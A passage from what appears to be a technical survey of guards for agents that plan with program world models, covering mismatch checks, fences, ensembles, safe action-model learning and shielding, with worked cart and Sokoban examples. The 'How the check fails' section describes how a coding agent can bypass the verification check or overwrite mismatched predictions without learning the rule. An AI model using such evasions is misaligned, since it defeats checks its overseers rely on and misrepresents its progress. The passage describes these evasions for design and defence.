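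Some of the differences between versions may be chance. The complete agent averaged 72.9 in this comparison but 84.8 in the main evaluation, on the same ten games with the same model. The comparison's limit of 2,000 actions doesn't explain the lower score, because in the main evaluation the agent reached its last cleared level within 956 actions in every game. If two runs of the complete agent can differ by 12 points, a gap of 10 or 14 points between versions is weak evidence, and even the 20-point gap is uncertain.

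This guard also helps under the scoring rule, which gives an agent only a quarter of the credit for a level if it takes twice as many actions as the human baseline. In the version without the check, 58% of all actions came after a mismatch in the same plan, so stopping early would raise the score even if the agent cleared no additional levels.

Comparisons with the benchmark's official set-up, which gives the model no tools, would exaggerate the value of the program and the check. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compact a long history. The fairer baseline for Schema is the same model with ordinary coding tools, which scored 58.7. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses a method that keeps the history in an external log and retrieves the relevant parts.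 Its developers cite research in which this method scored about as well as Schema with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. Agents using this method sometimes write and search their own transition models too, so the result doesn't show that programs are unnecessary.

### How the check fails

An agent can avoid the check by acting without the plan executor, which is possible in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* because the coding agent has direct access to the game. An agent can also remove a mismatch without learning the rule behind it, by overwriting the incorrect part of the predicted picture. The instructions in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tell the agent to treat any such override as temporary and as evidence that the program is missing a real mechanic. They also forbid planning outside the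 program.

Random events cause false alarms when the agent checks the program's predictions against what actually happens. If an enemy moves unpredictably and the program predicts a single position for it, the check will interrupt almost every plan. The check then has to ignore the enemy or accept any of several outcomes, and either change could hide a real error.

The check also comes after the action, so it can't prevent a first step that does permanent harm. Stopping a plan doesn't keep the planner from choosing it again, so the cart will keep pushing against the wall unless the agent revises its program or remembers the failure in some other way.

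### Looking less far ahead

A planner can avoid some errors by using a shorter horizon. In a 2015 paper, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found that a planner with an inaccurate model can perform better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it. In their experiments, the best horizon grew longer as the model had more data.

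Suppose that the task has discount factor γ\* and the planner uses a smaller one, γ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model predicts them correctly. Jiang and colleagues bound the loss by one term for shortsightedness and another for model error. Their second term depends on the number of samples, but the simulation lemma gives a version that uses the largest transition error, ε_T:

loss ≤ (γ\* − γ) / ((1 − γ\*)(1 − γ)) + γε_T / (1 − γ)²

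With γ\* = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the largest possible return is 100 and the bound is as follows:

| Planner's γ | Shortsightedness | Model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90.0 | 0.9 | 90.9 |
| 0.95 | 80.0 | 3.8 | 83.8 |
| 0.98 | 50.0 | 24.5 | 74.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The bounds are loose, but they show why an intermediate horizon can be best. Jiang and colleagues compare the effect to overfitting. A longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, and so more chances to pick one that only appears good.

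The formula doesn't help with a missing rule, because one wrong transition makes ε_T equal to 2, which raises the bound above 100 at γ = 0.98. A shorter horizon can still help if the false reward lies beyond it. Aguilar Martín's cart planner looks 40 steps ahead. In the program without the wall, 40 steps of steady pushing earns about 8.3 to the right and 5.7 to the left. Over 30 steps, the figures are 0.1 and 2.7, so a planner with that horizon would go left, where the real reward is.

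This works only because the false reward is farther away than the real one. If the track really were open, the same planner would earn about 17 when it could earn nearly 50. Nobody can choose the right cut-off from the program alone.

A related guard is to limit the amount of search, since further search can replace a working plan with a failing one. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* suggests testing a planner on about 50 separate problems before relying on it, by executing its plan after every round of search and counting how often it abandons a working plan. The test requires no retraining, but it requires an environment where failed plans are acceptable.

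### Fencing off refuted predictions

Replanning fails on the cart because the program still predicts open track beyond the wall. Aguilar Martín tested a planner that remembers where its predictions failed, without changing the program. It works as follows:

1. After each real step, compare the predicted state with the observed one.
2. If they differ, place a fence at the predicted position.
3. When an imagined run passes within a set distance of a fence, cut it there. Keep the reward it has collected so far and drop the rest.
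4. Choose the plan with the most remaining reward, and break ties in favour of the plan that ends farther from the nearest fence.

Suppose the wall is at 8 and the program predicts that the cart will reach 8.3. The cart stops at 8, so the planner puts a fence at 8.3. With a fence distance of 0.25, the planner cuts every imagined run that reaches 8.05. These runs no longer collect the false reward at 12, so the cart turns round.

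The fence has to stand at the predicted position, which is beyond the wall. The real cart can never get there, so the fence blocks no real route. When the fence stood at the cart's position before the failed step, the planner found ways around it. When a fence applied only at a particular velocity, the planner crossed it at a different one. The final version checks the whole path between two imagined positions, so a fast cart can't jump over the fence.

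The table gives the play cost, where 1 again means that the planner does as badly as random actions.

| Setting | Without fence | With fence | Average step of first contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, wall at 2 | 1.03 | 0.29 | 11.6 |
| Cart, wall at 8 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 25.1 |
| Cart, wall at 10 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 28.7 |
| Pendulum, stop at 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 7.0 |
| Pendulum, stop at 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 13.0 |
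| Patch field, nearest patches | 1.01 | 0.26 | 8.5 |
| Patch field, middle distance | 1.01 | 0.54 | 12.4 |
| Patch field, farthest patches | 1.01 | 0.86 | 15.3 |

One contact was enough in all eleven settings of the cart and the pendulum. The remaining harm is mostly lost time. With the wall at 8, the cart takes about 25 steps to reach it and another 36 to get back to the small reward, which leaves about 19 of the episode's 80 steps to collect that reward. If the program makes no wrong predictions, the planner behaves exactly as it would without the guard.

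A single fence separates the cart from everything beyond it on a line, but in a plane the planner can go around it. For a patch of radius 1 and a fence distance of 0.5, seven well-placed fences would cover the edge. The planner doesn't place them well, so it could add up to twelve before every new one fell within range of an earlier one. This maximum grows exponentially with the dimension of the boundary.

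The patch field also exposed a flaw in the tie-breaking rule. With the farthest patches, 7 of 20 episodes ended with the craft stuck at the edge of a patch, earning no more than it would have without the fence. The same happened in 2 of 20 episodes at the middle distance and in none at the nearest. In one episode, the planner placed 24 fences in a row at the same point.

In these episodes, the fence was so close that the planner cut every imagined run at its first step. All the plans then had the same reward, so the planner chose between them by distance from the fence. On a line, moving away from the fence always means moving away from the wall, but in a plane, a craft can increase its distance from the fence either by going round the patch or by heading straight through it. A rule that accounts for direction might fix this, but Aguilar Martín hasn't tested one.

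### Longer boundaries and invented obstacles

The ring-shaped zone has a much longer edge, and ordinary fences failed there. The play cost was 1.00 with or without them. The craft made about four contacts per episode, moving along the edge to a new unfenced spot each time.

Aguilar Martín then joined nearby fences into a line and extended it three units along the estimated edge. This lowered the cost only to 0.96 when the planner discarded its fences after each episode, but to 0.06 over 16 episodes when it kept them. With the fences kept, the craft touched the ring twice in the first episode and not at all after that, and its later returns equalled those of the planner with the true model.

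Two other ways of collecting contacts also worked when the planner kept its fences. Deliberately tracing the edge took 50 contacts in one episode, plus 11 more to close gaps, and gave a cost of 0.12. Waiting for ordinary contacts gave a cost of 0.15, with nine contacts over the 16 episodes.

Fences don't help when the program predicts an obstacle that doesn't exist. If the craft starts in the hole of the ring and its program treats the whole disc as a stopping zone, the program predicts that every plan will leave the craft where it is. The planner placed about 19 fences per episode, but the play cost stayed at 1.77 because cutting these plans short changed nothing.

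This error needs the opposite correction. Aguilar Martín recorded each point where the program predicted that the craft would freeze but it moved. If an imagined run later froze near one of those points, the planner used the ordinary equations of motion for that step instead. The cost fell to 0.03, and it fell quickly because the false rule produced a wrong prediction, and so a correction, at every step. But the method requires trusted equations for motion without obstacles.

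### Comparing several programs

The guards described so far work only after a prediction has failed. A planner can detect a possible bug earlier if the agent keeps several programs that all fit the recorded history. When their predictions differ, at least one program must be wrong, so the planner can treat the difference as a reason for caution.

Let R̂ᵢ(p) be the reward that program i predicts for plan p. One cautious score is

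score(p) = mean of R̂ᵢ(p) − λ × standard deviation of R̂ᵢ(p)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A stricter alternative is to score each plan by its lowest prediction:

score(p) = minᵢ R̂ᵢ(p)

If one of the programs is correct, the lowest prediction can't exceed the true reward, so the planner can't exploit the model by choosing a plan whose reward is overestimated.

The three Sokoban patches from the mirror-image puzzle are a good example. Suppose a solution earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.1. The false plan is "left, left, left", and the real solution takes nine moves.

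| Plan | General patch | Patch for right pushes | Patch for square (2, 4) | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, three moves | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.47 | −0.3 |
| Real, nine moves | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 |

The false plan wins on the mean alone, and would also win a majority vote. With λ = 1, its score falls to −0.10 and the real solution wins, but with λ = 0.5 it scores 0.13 and still wins. Ranking plans by their lowest prediction selects the real solution without requiring a choice of λ.

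The guard fails if every program has the same omission, as the cart programs did when their samples didn't show the wall. Before the agent first pushed one box into another, all its programs might have predicted that the boxes would merge, and the disagreement would have been zero.

Caution can also make a planner reject a good plan when one of the programs contains an invented rule. Four of the 62 pendulum programs include a second stop that doesn't exist. A planner that used the lowest prediction from all 62 would plan as if that stop were real, whereas those four programs would barely change an ordinary average.

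*PoE-World* (2025) keeps many small programs, but it combines them into one model instead of comparing complete alternatives. Each small program, called an expert, gives probabilities for some part of what happens next, such as how one type of object moves. The model multiplies the experts' predictions:

P(s′ | s, a) = (1/Z) × ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a)^wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of expert i, fitted to the recorded data, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting can switch off a bad rule by giving its expert a weight of zero, without rewriting the others. The probabilities also let a planner distinguish a likely outcome from a doubtful one. But weights can't supply a missing rule. If no expert covers locked doors, the combined model may give walking through them as high a probability as a single program would.

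Agents can also plan for several possible maps at once. In *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments* (2021), a neural network fills in the unseen parts of the environment in several ways, and a solver looks for the plan most likely to succeed across the resulting maps. If the agent hasn't finished after a fixed number of steps, it generates new maps using what it has seen since and plans again. This protects against a wrong guess about the map, but not against an error in the rules of movement, which all the maps share.

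### Allowing only actions that the data support

Safe action-model learning is even more cautious. Roni Stern and Brendan Juba introduced it in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017). The agent assumes that an action requires every fact that was true each time it saw the action succeed. It drops a fact from the requirements only after seeing the action succeed without that fact.

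In symbols, if the agent has seen action a turn state s into state s′ on several occasions, and each state is a set of facts, then

preconditions(a) = the intersection of all the observed s

effects(a) = the union of all the observed s′ \ s

where s′ \ s contains the facts that became true. Negative facts, such as "no box beyond", count as facts too.

Suppose a Sokoban agent has seen only successful pushes of a single box across open floor. The condition "no box beyond" held for every push, so it stays on the list of preconditions. The planner therefore can't push one box into another, which rules out the false three-move solution before the agent tries it.

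Any plan that the learned model allows is guaranteed to work. Every true precondition held whenever the action succeeded, so the learned list of preconditions contains all of them. The learned effects may leave out a true effect if that fact was already true before the action in every example. But then the fact is also on the list of preconditions, so it is already true whenever the planner uses the action.

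This guarantee requires a deterministic environment in which the agent sees every relevant fact. Preconditions must be lists of facts that all have to hold, and an action must have the same effects every time. A hidden timer would break the guarantee, and so would a door whose lock doesn't appear in the recorded state, because the agent couldn't include "the door is unlocked" among the action's preconditions.

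The drawback is that the agent fails at some solvable tasks. If none of the observed pushes involved a box touching a wall, the agent will also treat "the box isn't touching a wall" as a requirement for pushing. It would then need eleven moves instead of nine in the original Sokoban puzzle, and would find no solution to a puzzle where a box starts against a wall and has to be pushed.

More data gradually remove the unnecessary requirements. Stern and Juba proved a limit on how much data this takes, and a simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let K be the number of actions times the number of possible facts. A plan needs a particular pair if it uses that action when that fact is false. Suppose that the training plans and the solutions to new problems come from the same distribution. Then

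m = (K/ε) × ln(K/δ)

training plans are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, they include every pair that more than ε/K of plans need. The rarer pairs together affect at most a share ε of new problems. With ten actions, 50 facts and both ε and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 92,000 plans. This is a worst case, and an agent will often need far fewer, but complete safety can be expensive.

A numerical version for the cart might allow only positions that appear in the sample. This would keep the cart away from a wall it had never touched, but it would also rule out much of the left side of the track, where the real reward is, because only about 4% of random runs reach −6.

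### Optimism as a way to experiment

WorldCoder is optimistic in that its program must make the goal reachable as well as fit the data. Tang and colleagues express this as a logical constraint between the program and the planner, which requires that some sequence of actions earn a reward in the program. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), which adapts the method, WorldCoder revises its code after a wrong prediction and also when the planner can't find a plan that reaches the goal. In the second case, it revises the transition and reward functions together.

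Optimism can produce a plan based on a false assumption, but carrying out the plan tests that assumption. Suppose that an agent has never opened a door and the treasure lies behind one. A cautious agent might never try to open it, while an optimistic one might write a program in which a key opens the door, then fetch the key and try it.

This can be efficient. Suppose the agent starts with M candidate programs, one of them correct, and the environment is deterministic. If a plan fails, the program that predicted its success must be wrong, so the agent can discard it. The agent therefore makes at most M − 1 failed attempts. With 20 programs and plans of up to ten moves, it wastes at most 190 moves. A cautious agent has no such limit, because it may avoid the one action that would show which program is right.

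The argument assumes that the agent can try again after every failure. If a failed plan pushes a box into a corner or destroys a robot, the agent may learn the rule but lose the chance to use it. A rough test is to try a plan only if

p × G > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that it works, G is the gain if it does, and C is the cost of failure, including everything the agent can no longer do. What the agent learns from a failure can be subtracted from C. In a game with free restarts, even a small p may be enough. With an aircraft, the same p would not be.

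Agents can sometimes experiment where mistakes do little harm before making decisions where mistakes matter more. In one DiG-bench game described by Zeng and colleagues, the player has to work out which strings of letters satisfy a hidden rule. Practice questions carry no penalty, but the player loses a life for each wrong answer in the quiz. On one level, the agent first guessed that valid strings end in "a", then that they start and end in "a". Further practice questions refuted both guesses. After twelve practice questions, the agent's program required valid strings to have more a's than b's, and the agent answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

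*Twin* (2026) keeps WorldCoder's optimism but applies it during planning and goal discovery, where the agent looks for a reachable reward. The agent acts only on a program that reproduces every observed transition. WorldCoder requires the program itself to both fit the observations and make a reward reachable, which creates an incentive for the synthesizer to invent a route to the reward. Twin's stricter rule removes this incentive but can't stop accidental exploits. For example, a program that merges two boxes when one is pushed into the other fits every observed transition until the agent first makes that push.

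### Rules and controllers that don't depend on the model

A guard that uses the same program as the planner can make the same mistake. Some guards therefore rely on separate rules, sensors or controllers.

The planner can check invariants during the search as well as in tests. In Sokoban, it could reject any imagined state with fewer boxes than the starting position. It would then discard the false three-move solution and find the real nine-move one, even with the faulty line still in the program. The check takes little compute, but as in testing, it catches only impossible states and misses errors that produce possible ones.

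Another option is a separate controller that overrides the planner based on a sensor reading. Suppose the cart has a rangefinder that measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle. Full braking can reduce the cart's speed by 3 units per unit of time, so the cart can stop from speed v within a distance of v²/6. The controller would take over and brake whenever v²/6 is about to exceed d. With the wall at 8 and steady pushing from the start, it would begin to brake at a position of about 4.8.

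This would prevent the collision but wouldn't recover the lost reward. Once the cart had slowed down, the planner would push right again, and the cart would creep up to the wall and stay there. The agent also needs a rule that detects the lack of progress, and a controller that can do something more useful.

Lui Sha described a general design of this type in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple and thoroughly tested one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't recover from. Errors in the complex controller then don't endanger the system, as long as the monitor and the simple controller are sound.

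The fallback can be simple. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a simple rule with no lookahead did better than planning with a language model's guesses, so switching to it would have helped. But it scored 2.5 points less than planning with an exact program, so an unnecessary switch would have lost those points. The trigger therefore matters as much as the fallback, because a monitor that waits for several failed predictions may act too late, while one that reacts to every harmless mismatch will make the agent abandon a good program.

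A related method, shielding, blocks individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A designer writes a safety rule in formal logic and supplies a simplified model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm uses both to build a shield that allows only actions after which the agent can still keep obeying the rule. The simplified model needn't predict everything, but it must include every behaviour that could lead to a violation. If the designer derives the model from the faulty program, or forgets the same wall, the shield will let the cart through.
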